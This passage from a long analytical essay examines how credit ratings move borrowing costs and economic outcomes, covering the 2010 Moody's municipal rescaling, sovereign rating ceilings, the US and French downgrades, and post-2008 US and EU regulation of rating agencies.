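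An agency can influence policy without wanting to if ministers believe that a downgrade will lose them votes or money. In Greece, Ireland and Portugal, nobody has managed to separate that influence from the conditions of the rescue loans, which required cuts regardless of the ratings. In *EU Mulls Ban on Rating Troubled Countries*, Nicolas Véron of Bruegel, a research institute in Brussels, told Fox Business that politicians overestimated the effect of ratings and underestimated that of their own statements. The European Commission was then proposing to let the EU's markets supervisor suspend ratings of troubled countries, an early step towards the EU rules that followed.

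Candelon and colleagues worry most about a downgrade that comes just after a government has begun a programme to repair its finances. The downgrade relies on data from before the programme, yet the higher interest rates that follow can undo the programme's effects. They want agencies to judge instead whether a country will be able to refinance its debt in the long run, taking into account the effects of the rating itself. An agency would then have to predict whether the government will keep its promises, which would depend partly on the rating it was about to publish.

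## Measuring what a rating does by itself

Agencies usually cut a rating because the borrower's finances have got worse, and lenders would charge more for that even without the downgrade. Suppose a government's budget deteriorates enough to add 0.4 percentage points to its bond yields, and the downgrade that follows adds 0.1 points. Anyone who only compares yields before and after will attribute all 0.5 points to the downgrade.

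A better test needs a rating that changed for a reason unrelated to the borrower. It also needs similar borrowers whose ratings did not change, because interest rates move for everyone. The estimated effect of the rating is the change in yield for borrowers whose ratings changed minus the change for the others over the same period, which economists call difference-in-differences. The estimate is correct only if the two groups' yields would have moved in parallel without the rating change.

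### The 2010 rescaling of American municipal ratings

American towns, counties and school districts borrow by selling municipal bonds, and for decades Moody's graded these on a separate scale. A municipal grade reflected how likely the borrower was to need extraordinary help from a higher level of government to avoid default. Grades on Moody's global scale, used for companies and national governments, reflected the losses lenders could expect. Municipal borrowers seldom default, so a given grade generally meant a safer bond on the municipal scale than on the global one.

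In April and May 2010 Moody's moved its municipal ratings to the global scale, which raised many of them by up to three notches. *Do Credit Rating Agencies Influence Elections?* (Cunha, Ferreira and Silva, 2022) reports that the upgrades covered nearly 18,000 local governments and bonds worth more than $2.2 trillion. Fitch made a similar change that April. Moody's stated that the move "does not reflect an improvement in credit quality". It also handled ordinary upgrades and downgrades separately, so the rescaling contained almost no new information about any particular town.

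*The Economic Effects of Public Financing* (Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira, 2015 draft) compared the upgraded local governments with others whose ratings already fitted the global scale. Moody's ratings of new bonds rose by about half a notch more in the upgraded group. S&P had always used a single scale and changed nothing, and its ratings of the same bonds showed no significant difference between the groups. If the upgraded local governments had been getting safer, S&P's analysts would probably have noticed too.

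Relative to the other group, the upgraded governments' bond issues grew by about 11% after the rescaling, and their yields fell by about 10 basis points. If the effect is proportional, a full notch would lower yields by about 20 basis points, which is less than either estimate by Afonso and colleagues for the European Union. Adelino and colleagues also compared counties. A county where every local government was upgraded issued about 22% more debt than one with no upgrades, at yields 32 to 42 basis points lower. The 10-basis-point estimate is probably more reliable because it compares each issuer with itself, while a county's average also depends on which of its towns sold bonds that year.

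The upgrades raised local government employment by about 6% in fully upgraded counties, relative to counties with no upgrades, and private employment by about 3%. The private gains were in shops, restaurants, schools and health care, which depend on local spending, and not in manufacturing. The two groups of counties had followed similar trends for two years before the upgrades, and the counties without upgrades partly caught up later.

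Lower interest costs can't have paid for those jobs, because 10 basis points on an average bond issue of $4.5 million is $4,500 a year. The money had to come from extra borrowing, and the published version of the study, Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2017), attributes the spending to higher debt capacity. It estimates that each extra dollar spent raised local income by $1.90 and that each job cost $20,000 a year.

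Some of the draft's figures look too high. It reports that total wages rose about 10% more in upgraded counties but employment rose by little more than 3%, which would mean the average worker's pay rose by over 6% in a year. Limiting the comparison to local governments that Moody's rated reduced the gain in private employment to about 1%. We can be more confident about the direction of the effect than its size. The effect on default risk, which a rating is supposed to describe, is also unclear, because upgraded towns paid lower interest rates but borrowed more.

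### Why investors reacted to a relabelling

One explanation is the capital rules for banks and insurers, which make a bond with a higher grade cheaper to hold even if the buyer knows it is no safer. However, *Credit ratings and the cost of municipal financing* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen, 2018) concluded that ratings mattered to investors apart from any rules. *Do Rating Agencies Benefit from Providing Higher Ratings?* (Beatty, Gillette and colleagues, 2019) summarises the evidence, reporting that yields fell most on bonds that small private investors were likely to hold and on bonds from less transparent governments. Investors with few other sources of information seemed to price bonds by their letter grade. On a conservative estimate, the lower grades of the old scale had cost municipalities an extra $1 billion in interest.

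*Are investors fixated on credit ratings?* attributes the same price moves to investors fixating on the grade itself. Moody's had discussed the purpose of the change as early as 2002, and for most bonds it published the conversion formula before applying it. Investors could have worked out the new grades in advance, yet prices still moved when Moody's applied them. Whether the grade is useful as information is a separate question. This explanation strengthens the evidence of influence, because a forecaster who can move prices by relabelling bonds can influence them without knowing anything new.

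Not all the evidence agrees. Kriz and Xiao (2017), in *The impact of rating recalibration on municipal bond yield spreads*, found that after the rescaling the spreads of bonds rated Aaa, Aa and A rose by about 15 basis points relative to a risk-free comparison group. This could happen without any single bond's yield rising, because moving weaker bonds up into a category such as Aa can raise its average yield. If investors had priced bonds purely by their letter rating, the average would have stayed the same. The rise therefore suggests that investors partly discounted the relabelling, which is compatible with upgraded towns paying less than before.

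The rescaling affected more than bond prices. Beatty and colleagues used data from Texas and California, where municipalities' rating fees are public, and found that Moody's and Fitch earned higher fees and gained market share, as critics of the issuer-pays model would expect. *The Effect of Credit Ratings on Disclosure* found that upgraded municipalities then published less financial information, which may leave investors more dependent on the ratings. Cunha and colleagues found that, in elections for governor, the governing party's vote share was about 0.7 percentage points higher in counties where the share of upgraded local governments was 10% higher than in neighbouring counties. The effect was stronger where people searched more often for news about credit ratings.

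### Companies limited by their government's rating

A government's credit rating sets an upper limit, called the sovereign ceiling, on the ratings of companies based in its country. This limit has loosened over the years, but exceptions remain rare. In *Bank and sovereign credit ratings during the European debt crisis*, Alsakka, ap Gwilym and Vu (2013) examined the month-end ratings of 84 European banks from 2006 to 2012. Banks were rated above their government in about 1% of Fitch's ratings and 4% of Moody's. According to *Sovereign Risk Ceilings* (2026), from Columbia University's research centre CCSI, the ceiling still limits the availability, cost and length of foreign loans to borrowers in developing economies.

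*The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* (Almeida, Cunha and colleagues, 2017) uses the ceiling to separate the effect of a company's rating from the effect of its health. Suppose a government is rated A, and two companies in that country are rated A and A-minus. If an agency cuts the government to A-minus, it will normally cut the first company too, while the second can keep its rating. The first company is the stronger of the two, so if only the country's troubles mattered, it should suffer no more than the second. Any extra damage to the first company probably comes from the downgrade.

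*The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* covered companies outside finance in 80 countries from 1990 to 2013. It matched companies rated at or above their government with similar ones rated below it in the same country and year. In the year the government was downgraded, investment by the higher-rated companies fell by 8.9 percentage points, from 26.6% of their capital to 17.7%, compared with 2.6 points for the lower-rated ones. The higher-rated companies' new borrowing, net of repayments, fell from 7.5% of assets to 2.4%, compared with a drop of 2.3 points for the lower-rated ones, as Gillum (2017) reports in a digest of the paper. Yields on the higher-rated companies' bonds rose by 34 basis points more than the other group's within three months and 61 points more within six. Almeida and colleagues consider the evidence on borrowing weaker than the evidence on investment.

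In periods when a government had fiscal trouble but no agency downgraded it, the two groups of companies did not differ noticeably in investment, borrowing or yields. This supports the design because a government in trouble might squeeze its largest and most successful companies hardest, which would hurt the capped group whatever their ratings, and that should also have happened in fiscal crises without a downgrade.

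Bank capital rules may explain part of the effect. Under the standard approach of Basel II, an international agreement of 2004, a bank weights a loan to a company at 50% if the company is rated between A-plus and A-minus, and at 100% if it is rated between BBB-plus and BB-minus. With a minimum capital ratio of 8%, a $100 loan requires $4 of capital at either A or A-minus, but $8 one notch lower, at BBB-plus. Almeida and colleagues found larger effects for the downgrades that mattered most under these rules. They advise caution because they had only 73 capped companies and could not divide them much further.

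Banks are also subject to the ceiling. Adelino and Ferreira (2014) found that after a sovereign downgrade, banks at the ceiling cut their lending and raised their loan rates more than similar banks below it. They also cut lending to foreign borrowers, so weaker demand at home is unlikely to be the cause. These results quantify the link from a government's rating to the growth on which its tax revenue depends, a part of the downgrade loop that the euro crisis studies had mostly assumed.

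### Three downgrades of the United States

No country is similar enough to the United States to serve as a comparison, so the available evidence is how yields on US government bonds (Treasuries) changed when each of the three large agencies took away the country's top rating. The yield changes in the table come from Advisor Perspectives (2025), which publishes investment commentary.

| Announced | Agency | Change | Ten-year Treasury yield on the next trading day |
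|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2011 | S&P | AAA to AA-plus | down 24 basis points |
| 1 August 2023 | Fitch | AAA to AA-plus | up 6 basis points |
| 16 May 2025 | Moody's | Aaa to Aa1 (equivalent to AA-plus) | down 3 basis points, after an early rise of 6 to 7 |

S&P downgraded the United States in 2011 after a long dispute in Congress over the debt ceiling, the legal limit on federal borrowing. The dispute ended with the Budget Control Act, which capped part of federal spending. S&P considered the savings too small and American policymaking less stable and predictable than before. A few hours before publishing, it sent a draft to the Treasury, whose officials found that its forecast of federal debt ten years ahead was about $2 trillion too high.

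S&P's mistake was to assume that, without the savings, spending set by Congress each year would grow as fast as the economy, while the official savings estimate started from slower growth. Switching to the official baseline lowered projected debt in 2021 from $22.1 trillion to $20.1 trillion, or from 93% to 85% of GDP, according to Standard & Poor's (2011). The company said this had no effect on its decision because it looks mainly three to five years ahead, and projected debt for 2015 fell only from 81% to 79% of GDP.

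A Treasury official, John Bellows, called S&P's mistake a "basic math error". He accused S&P of keeping its conclusion while changing its main reason from economics to politics. The economist John Taylor replied in *Treasury Versus S&P on the Downgrade* (2011), on his blog Economics One, that the two sides had used different assumptions and that faster spending growth was not unreasonable. Taylor is right that S&P's arithmetic was sound. But S&P had subtracted savings measured from one baseline from a forecast built on another, so the total was meaningless whichever baseline was more realistic. A post for the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, called the error understandable but "remarkably sloppy". It also argued, against S&P, that eight points of GDP was a meaningful change to the path of the debt.

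The Congressional Research Service's *Standard & Poor's Downgrade of U.S. Government Long-Term Debt*, written for members of Congress a few days later, concluded that the downgrade told markets nothing new about the budget except that S&P's analysts were pessimistic. As with the municipal rescaling, one would therefore expect any reaction to come from the grade itself. Yields fell, but the fall can't all be attributed to the downgrade, because share prices were dropping around the world and frightened investors were buying Treasuries for safety. If the downgrade added to their fear, it may even have reduced the government's borrowing costs.

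The later cuts also coincided with other news. In 2023 the Treasury announced larger bond auctions the day after Fitch acted. In May 2025 Republicans in Congress were advancing a bill that was expected to add trillions of dollars to the deficit. Fortune (2025) reported that the 30-year yield rose more than 10 basis points, passing 5%, on the Monday after Moody's announcement. Fox Business' *Moody's downgraded US credit rating* reported that the ten-year yield peaked at 4.56% that day, then fell to about 4.45%.

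Gulf News' *US loses last top credit rating with downgrade from Moody's* reports that Moody's named higher Treasury yields among the pressures on American finances in 2025. In 2011, S&P warned that higher interest rates could lead it to cut the rating again, to AA, in a statement published by CBS News (2011). So higher yields can lead to lower ratings for the United States too, which is half of the downgrade loop. But downgrades have so little effect on US yields that the loop has almost nothing to amplify.

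### Why Treasury yields barely moved

An investor who sells a downgraded town's bonds can buy another town's, but there is no alternative to Treasuries of similar size and safety. Banks and traders pledge Treasuries to secure loans and derivatives, in amounts that the Congressional Research Service put at up to $4 trillion in 2011, and central banks around the world hold them as reserves.

Treasuries are also promises to pay dollars, and the Federal Reserve can create dollars and buy the bonds. Lenders might fear inflation, or a Congress that refuses to raise the debt ceiling, but they have little reason to fear that the government will default because other lenders have left, so there is no such panic for a rating to trigger. Japan also borrows in its own currency, and its yields stayed well below American ones after an agency cut its rating to AA in 2002.

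A rating also matters less when prices already reflect what the agency knows. In 2011 investors traded more than half a trillion dollars of Treasuries a day, and every trade involved a judgment about American credit. Moody's signalled its 2025 cut to the US rating in November 2023, when it lowered the outlook to negative. A Morningstar strategist quoted in Axios' *Markets flinch on Moody's news* (2025) called the problems behind the cut well known and "priced into" the market. Many small municipal bonds trade rarely and few analysts follow them, so the rating may be much of what a buyer knows about them.

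Finally, few rules forced anyone to sell. Mutual funds that invest in American government debt generally promise to hold that debt and don't specify a grade. Money market funds must hold top-quality assets, but they buy short-term debt, and S&P had not changed the short-term rating. Pension funds usually require only an investment-grade rating, and the lowest of those is far below AA-plus. Basel II let banks hold no capital against government debt rated AA-minus or higher, so the rating would have had to fall three more notches, to A-plus, to cross the nearest threshold. On the day of S&P's cut, American regulators announced that the capital treatment of Treasuries would not change.

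A one-day price move can't rule out a slow effect. If Moody's outlook change in 2023 raised yields, the 2025 figure misses it. The Congressional Research Service thought the 2011 downgrade might be one step in a gradual loss of the dollar's central role. But if borrowers and investors did eventually abandon Treasuries, as predicted in 2011, the change could have many causes and would be very hard to trace to a rating.

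### France in 2025

France is an intermediate case because it is a large borrower but cannot create euros by itself. Fitch cut its rating from AA-minus to A-plus on 12 September 2025, four days after François Bayrou's government lost a confidence vote over its plans for budget savings. S&P made the same cut on 17 October. On the next trading day after each announcement, the French ten-year yield moved by only a few basis points. Investors had reacted earlier, and by the time Fitch acted, France was paying about as much to borrow as Italy, which Fitch rated several notches lower.

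The cut from AA-minus to A-plus crossed the Basel threshold that the American downgrades had stayed above. But European banks did not have to respond, because EU rules let them hold member states' euro debt without any capital against default, whatever the rating. The bonds also remained in the ECB's top group of collateral, which goes down to A-minus. Fitch had cut Austria, Belgium and Finland by a notch each earlier that year, and their bonds stayed in that group too.

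### How much power the agencies have over different borrowers

Each measured effect is a lower bound on the agencies' performative power, and the bound varies greatly with the borrower.

| Borrowers | Change in rating | Change in yield relative to comparison group, or over one day |
|---|---|---|
| American local governments, 2010 | about half a notch up | 10 basis points lower on new bonds |
| Companies at the sovereign ceiling | cut along with their government | 34 basis points higher after three months, 61 after six |
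| The United States, 2011 to 2025 | one notch down, three times | between 24 lower and 6 higher |

The municipal estimate comes closest to an average effect over a whole population because a single decision affected thousands of borrowers at once. But Moody's moved the average bond by only half a notch, though it could have moved it much further. The American estimates are also a poor guide to the effect of a larger change, because the three one-notch cuts crossed no important threshold, while a cut to BB-plus would cross nearly all of them. However, an agency that made such a cut without a good reason would lose its credibility, so it is not clear that the cut should count as an option.

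The company estimate applies only to companies at the ceiling, and most borrowers are below it. In the data of Alsakka and colleagues, between a tenth and a sixth of European bank ratings were at or above the government's. If the same proportion held for companies, and a sovereign downgrade affected no others, the rise of 61 basis points would average between 6 and 10 basis points across all companies. That average would make the agencies look fairly harmless, even though companies at the ceiling cut their investment by a third.

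## The United States after 2008: conflicts of interest, disclosure and reliance on ratings

The most damaging ratings in the United States were too high. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis of 2008, Moody's gave its top grade, Aaa, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. These securities pay investors from a pool of home loans. The issuer divides the claims on the pool into layers, and the bottom layer absorbs the first losses, so the top layers can be much safer than the average loan. The commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated Aaa in 2006. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2011 that agencies had cut to speculative grade more than 90% of the AAA ratings on 2006 and 2007 securities backed by subprime loans, which are made to borrowers with weak credit.

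These ratings influenced the outcomes they described. *Unfinished Business*, a critique from the free-market Reason Foundation, argues that lenient ratings drew too much money into mortgages and so inflated house prices. While prices rose, borrowers who could not pay could sell the house or refinance, so few loans defaulted and the ratings looked accurate. In July 2007, after prices had started falling, Moody's and S&P downgraded hundreds of mortgage securities within days. The Senate subcommittee thought these downgrades, perhaps more than any other event, had triggered the crisis, because many investors could not keep bonds with low ratings and had to sell them at the same time.

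The eventual losses were smaller than the downgrades implied. In a 2018 study of payments on mortgage securities without a government guarantee, the economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig found that securities originally rated AAA had lost an average of 2.3% by the end of 2013. That is a lot for a AAA bond but little for a speculative-grade one. Low interest rates and federal help for homeowners probably held losses down, so the result does not mean the original ratings were right. It does suggest that the agencies first rated these securities too high and then, within a few years, too low.

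### Who pays for a rating

Rating agencies once made their money by selling ratings to investors. Moody's began charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. In a 2012 paper, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used the gap between those dates to test the effect of this issuer-pays model. While only Moody's charged companies, S&P gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise came in bonds that would bring higher fees or were of lower quality, where an agency had the most to gain from leniency.

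Mortgage securities made the conflict worse because a few banks brought most of the deals to market and could take their business to another agency. The commission reported that Moody's revenue from structured products, which include mortgage securities, grew from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, when it was 44% of the company's total revenue.

Issuers could also show a deal to several agencies and hire the one with the most favourable view, a practice known as ratings shopping. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in 2009 that shopping inflates published ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose that an agency's grade is equally likely to be one notch too low, exactly right or one notch too high, and that agencies err independently. If an issuer consults three agencies and publishes the best grade, that grade has a 19/27 chance of being too high and a 1/27 chance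 of being too low, and is on average two thirds of a notch too high. If the securities are so complicated that the errors are twice as large, the average inflation doubles to one and a third notches. An investor who knows about shopping can allow for it, but a capital rule based on the letter grade applies to the inflated grade, so the issuer still profits.

More competition between agencies gives issuers more to choose from. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied Fitch's growth as a rival to Moody's and S&P in a 2011 paper and found that, as Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings rose, tracked bond yields less closely and became worse at predicting default. This complicates the case for breaking up the industry, which remains concentrated. SEC staff put the three large agencies' share of all outstanding ratings at 94% at the end of 2023, compared with 98.8% in 2007. The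 total is dominated by government bonds, and smaller agencies do better elsewhere:

| Share of outstanding ratings, end of 2023 | S&P | Moody's | Fitch | Seven others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 50% | 32% | 12% | 6% |
| Government securities | 55% | 34% | 10% | 1% |
| Companies outside finance and insurance | 43% | 26% | 17% | 14% |
| Asset-backed securities | 20% | 27% | 20% | 33% |
| Insurance companies | 32% | 12% | 15% | 41% |

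The most direct remedy for ratings shopping is to stop issuers from choosing the agency. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have had a public board pick the agency to rate each new structured security. The final law replaced the board with a study. The SEC's staff reported on the idea in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion. That took place in 2013, but the commission never set up the board.

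Opponents feared that investors would treat an assigned rating as officially approved and rely on it more. A board would also have needed a way to tell good agencies from bad ones in order to reward good work. An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, offers some evidence for independent assignment. Instead of letting factories choose their auditors, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings checked. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. But an inspector can check a smoke reading the same week, whereas the record needed to check a credit rating takes years to build up.

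### Examinations and published records

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the crisis, in July 2010. Rating agencies could already register with the SEC under a 2006 law, and most rules and contracts that refer to ratings accept only those of registered agencies. Dodd-Frank created an Office of Credit Ratings within the SEC and required it to examine every registered agency each year. Examiners check, among other things, whether an agency follows its own methods, how it manages conflicts of interest and how it handles complaints. They may not judge the ratings themselves, because the law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Its staff also stress that registration does not mean the SEC endorses an agency.

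The early examinations found basic failures. Carrier Management (2013) reported that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methods in determining ratings, and that four smaller agencies had not separated their analysts from their business staff. The SEC report of January 2025, on examinations that ended in September 2024, has findings against eight of the ten registered agencies. Staff classed three as material deficiencies, meaning that they could undermine the quality or objectivity of a rating or might breach anti-fraud law:

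- At a large agency, an analyst voted on the rating of an issuer whose securities the analyst owned.
- A medium-sized agency left out part of its own method when rating one borrower and took about five years to notice, although several committees had reviewed the rating.
- At a small agency, a senior employee involved in sales discussed the need for certain rating changes with an analyst, and a hastily arranged committee then took them up. The agency denied that this was an attempt to influence the ratings.

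The first and third cases are conflicts of interest, so the examinations do catch some of the problems they were meant to catch. It is harder to tell whether they have improved ratings, because the examiners have no measure of rating quality. The public reports also don't name the agencies, so an investor who reads about the missing part of the method can't find out whose rating it affected.

The third case also bears on the Act's requirement that agencies keep sales and marketing away from rating decisions. The SEC made this a flat ban in August 2014. The need for a ban had become clear in commercial mortgage securities, where the SEC accused S&P of loosening its standards in 2011, a year after the Act, to win business. In January 2015 S&P agreed to pay more than $77 million to the SEC and two states and to stay out of part of that market for a year. Banning salespeople from rating committees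 does not stop analysts from knowing who pays. SEC staff also found that one small agency's performance system rewarded analysts for working as fast as possible, without regard to quality. The agency has since dropped that system.

Disclosure is the other main tool. The U.S. Code section *Registration of nationally recognized statistical rating organizations* requires an applicant to file its procedures and methods, along with statistics on how its ratings have performed over short, medium and long periods. Agencies must also publish the history of individual ratings so that outsiders can calculate their own statistics, and outsiders need to know that those histories are complete. The SEC report found that one large agency had left a significant number of ratings out of its published histories for several years, and that another had no policy requiring it to announce every kind of significant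 error in its methods.

The Act also ended the rating agencies' exemption from a disclosure rule, which bars American companies from giving market-moving information to selected people before the public gets it. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit* (2017), the agencies expected little change in practice because companies could still share information with anyone who promised to keep it confidential.

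### Lawsuits and free speech

For decades, rating agencies faced little legal risk from a bad rating. An SEC rule exempted agencies from the liability that accountants and other experts accept when a company quotes them in the legal documents for a bond sale. The Dodd-Frank Act repealed that rule and made it easier for investors to sue agencies. Investors now only had to allege that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the facts behind a rating.

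The repeal took effect with the Act, and the agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. Another SEC rule required issuers of asset-backed securities, which pay investors from pools of debts such as car loans and credit card balances, to include the ratings in the sale documents. Issuers could not comply without the agencies' consent, so public sales stopped. On 22 July 2010, a day after President Obama signed the Act, SEC staff told Ford Motor Credit, the carmaker's lending arm, that they would not object if it left the ratings out. The waiver was to last six months, but in November the staff extended it indefinitely, and in 2014 the SEC dropped the requirement. Investors went on using ratings, and the agencies never took on the liability that Congress had intended.

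The agencies could stop the market because so many buyers needed a rating before they could buy. A penalty for bad forecasts is hard to enforce when customers need the forecasts and the forecasters can stop providing them.

Rating agencies have argued in court that a rating is an opinion, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects as it protects a newspaper editorial. This defence succeeded against a school district in Jefferson County, Colorado, which sold bonds in 1993 without hiring Moody's. Moody's published a negative view of the district's finances on the day of the sale anyway. Buyers withdrew, and the district had to offer better terms, which it said lost it $769,000. A federal appeals court ruled for Moody's in 1999 because nobody could prove the opinion false. In 2009 a New York judge, Shira Scheindlin, refused to extend the protection to ratings that an agency had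 given only to a select group of investors, and her reasoning implies that agencies have the strongest defence for the ratings that reach the most people.

The two largest penalties didn't depend on the Act's new liability. In 2013 the Justice Department sued S&P under a 1989 law against fraud that harms banks, accusing it of lying when it called its mortgage ratings objective. S&P argued that such general claims were not promises anyone should rely on, but the judge let the case proceed. In February 2015 S&P settled with the department, 19 states and the District of Columbia for $1.375 billion. It admitted no breach of the law but acknowledged that business concerns had affected its decisions about rating models. It also withdrew its accusation that the government had sued in revenge for the 2011 downgrade of the United States. Moody's settled similar claims in January 2017 for almost $864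 million and acknowledged that it had applied a more lenient standard to some securities than it had told the public. In both cases the government challenged the agencies' claims about their own methods, and those claims were easier to prove false than a rating.

### Caution without accuracy

Congress expected the threat of lawsuits under the Dodd-Frank Act to make ratings more accurate. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, compared corporate bond ratings before and after the Act and found no such improvement. After the Act, the agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades became less informative to investors.

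Dimitrov and colleagues explain this with the economist Stephen Morris's 2001 model of reputation. In the model, an honest adviser who fears looking biased avoids giving the advice that a biased adviser would give, even when it is correct. After 2008 the public suspected agencies of inflating ratings, so an analyst who found a company on the border between BBB-minus and BB-plus could protect the agency by choosing BB-plus. Readers could no longer tell whether a BB-plus meant weak finances or a cautious agency, so a downgrade gave them less reason to sell.

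This result calls for some caution too, because the study counts a speculative rating as a false warning if the company does not default within a year, and most companies with such ratings don't. Even a warning that prevented a default by persuading managers to borrow less would count as false. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that companies with low ratings did cut their borrowing and investment after the Act, compared with similar companies that had no rating. They consider this a cost, because the companies were avoiding a downgrade that might have had little to do with their health. The cuts could also have been a response to useful warnings, and neither study distinguishes between these explanations.

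Dimitrov and colleagues' data end before the SEC issued its main rules on conflicts and disclosure in August 2014, so they measured the effect of legal threats and public anger. They also studied only corporate bonds, whereas the worst failures had been in mortgage securities.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

The Act also sought to end mechanical reliance on ratings. According to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the American states coordinate insurance rules, the SEC created its category of recognised agencies in the mid-1970s in order to use their ratings in regulation. Other regulators followed, and their rules gave private opinions legal force. Section 939A of the Act ordered federal regulators to find every rule that relied on ratings and replace the ratings with another standard of creditworthiness.

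The SEC was still removing references to ratings from its rules in June 2023, 13 years after the Dodd-Frank Act required it to. Bank regulators had replaced their main references by 2013. Basel II tied the capital for a company loan to the company's rating, but the new American rules require $8 for a $100 loan to almost any company. A downgrade therefore no longer forces a bank to find more capital for such a loan. However, a loan to a very safe company now needs as much capital as a loan to one close to default, which gives banks a reason to prefer the riskier company and its higher interest rate. For loans to foreign governments, regulators replaced ratings with a risk score published by the OECD, which moved the influence to a different forecaster.

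Companies changed how they bought ratings after the reform, which suggests that it had some effect. Many rules used the lower of two ratings or the middle one of three. If S&P rated a bond investment grade and Moody's did not, a third rating, usually from Fitch, could settle the matter in the issuer's favour. *The Game Changer* found that after the Act, companies near the border were less likely to seek a third rating, and that when they did, it moved their spreads much less. Both results would be expected if the tie-breaker had lost part of its legal value. But the Act also changed agencies' liability, so the study can't isolate the effect of section 939A.

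The section does not bind private parties or the states, so pension funds and fund managers can still write rating limits into their contracts, and state insurance regulators could keep ratings in their rules.

State regulators had already stopped using ratings for mortgage securities. Insurers held large amounts of these bonds when the mass downgrades came, and the downgrades would have required them to raise capital or sell. From 2009 the NAIC instead hired two investment firms, Pimco and BlackRock, to estimate the expected loss on each bond, and compared the estimate with the bond's value in the insurer's accounts. An insurer that had written a $100 bond down to $60 and could expect to recover $75 faced no further expected loss, so it needed very little capital, however low the rating.

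Becker and Marcus Opp found in a 2013 paper that by 2012 insurers needed about $3.7 billion of capital for these securities, compared with about $19.4 billion under the old system. They found no sign that Pimco or BlackRock had exploited the role for their own trading. In a 2022 paper with Farzad Saidi, they showed that insurers became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded bonds. The reform had thus stopped downgrades from forcing insurers to sell mortgage securities, but it had also removed most of the capital that protects policyholders when losses are worse than expected. Insurers went on to buy a larger share of newly issued risky mortgage securities.

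### Private ratings held by insurers

For most other bonds, an insurer's required capital still depends on a rating. A growing number of these ratings are private, meaning the agency gives them only to the borrower or to certain investors. Between 2018 and 2025, American life insurers' holdings of privately rated assets grew from $46 billion to $481 billion, or from 1.5% to 12% of their bond portfolios, according to a 2026 study by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, as reported by Institutional Investor. SEC staff report that small and medium-sized agencies issue more than 80% of the private ratings on insurers' investments, and that Egan-Jones and KBRA issue the most.

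Part of the growth in private ratings seems to be a response to the rules. In 2021 the NAIC adopted a finer scale of capital charges, so a one-notch difference in rating more often changes how much capital an insurer must hold. Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026) found that insurers under pressure from a capital reform moved into privately rated bonds, which had higher ratings than other bonds from the same issuer and higher yields than other bonds with the same rating. After they adjusted for the inflated ratings, much of the apparent improvement in the insurers' safety disappeared. Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, found that the life insurers most affected by a proposed change in capital charges greatly increased their use of private ratings.

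According to The Royal Gazette, the Columbia researchers found that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated ones with the same grade. Yet agencies downgraded the privately rated assets less often. The researchers estimated that the private grades were 2.5 to 3.3 notches too high.

Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), writing for KBRA, dispute this. They object that the study counts a loss whenever an insurer records one in its accounts, which can happen without a default, and that it treats a loss of one dollar the same as a loss of millions. They add that the study does not identify which agency gave each rating, and that its strongest results come from speculative-grade bonds, about 10% of the privately rated total. The extra capital implied by the study, about $4 billion, is only about 0.5% of the industry's capital.

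These objections weaken the estimate for the whole market more than they weaken the finding about speculative bonds, where KBRA concedes that the evidence points to a possible gap. The small total is also weak evidence about any one insurer, because private ratings may not be spread evenly among insurers. KBRA's *Private and Public Ratings* (2026) reports that the agency's private and public ratings are about equally stable, at roughly 96%. Stability is poor evidence of accuracy, because an agency that fails to notice a borrower's decline will also have stable ratings.

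A private rating has less of the influence that worried European governments, because it can't start a run among lenders who never see it. But it can still change how much capital an insurer holds, and outsiders can't check it. In the shopping example, the buyer of the bond would now have the same interest in a high grade as the seller.

The NAIC admitted in 2024 that accepting any registered agency's rating without checking it may amount to "blind reliance", because the SEC cannot check it either. That August it adopted a procedure for substituting its own assessment when a rating seems unreasonable, and according to NAIC (2026) minutes, the procedure is now in operation. A draft framework from NAIC (2026) would also test whether ratings correspond to later defaults and losses across comparable securities. This would be the first systematic check by an American regulator on whether the ratings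 it relies on are right, but because defaults are rare, the tests will need years of data.

The SEC has used its powers over registration. Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the SEC refused to exempt Egan-Jones from a rule that bars an agency from rating a client that provides 10% or more of its revenue. In August it declined the company's application to rate government and asset-backed securities. Egan-Jones (2026) said it expected it could address any concerns. Volkova's *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit* (2026) reports that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, said in October that private credit did not seem to add to risks to the financial system for now, but that regulators needed more information about an opaque market.

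## The European Union: a supervisor, a calendar for sovereign ratings and liability

American lawmakers acted mainly because ratings had been too high. European lawmakers also blamed the agencies for the downgrades of the euro crisis, and in 2013 they passed rules specifically for ratings of governments. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, justified the rules in a memo by saying that a downgrade has "the immediate effect of making a country's borrowing more expensive" (quoted in Binici and Hutchison, 2018, *Do credit rating agencies provide valuable information*). The rules thus rest on the idea that predicting a default can make it more likely.

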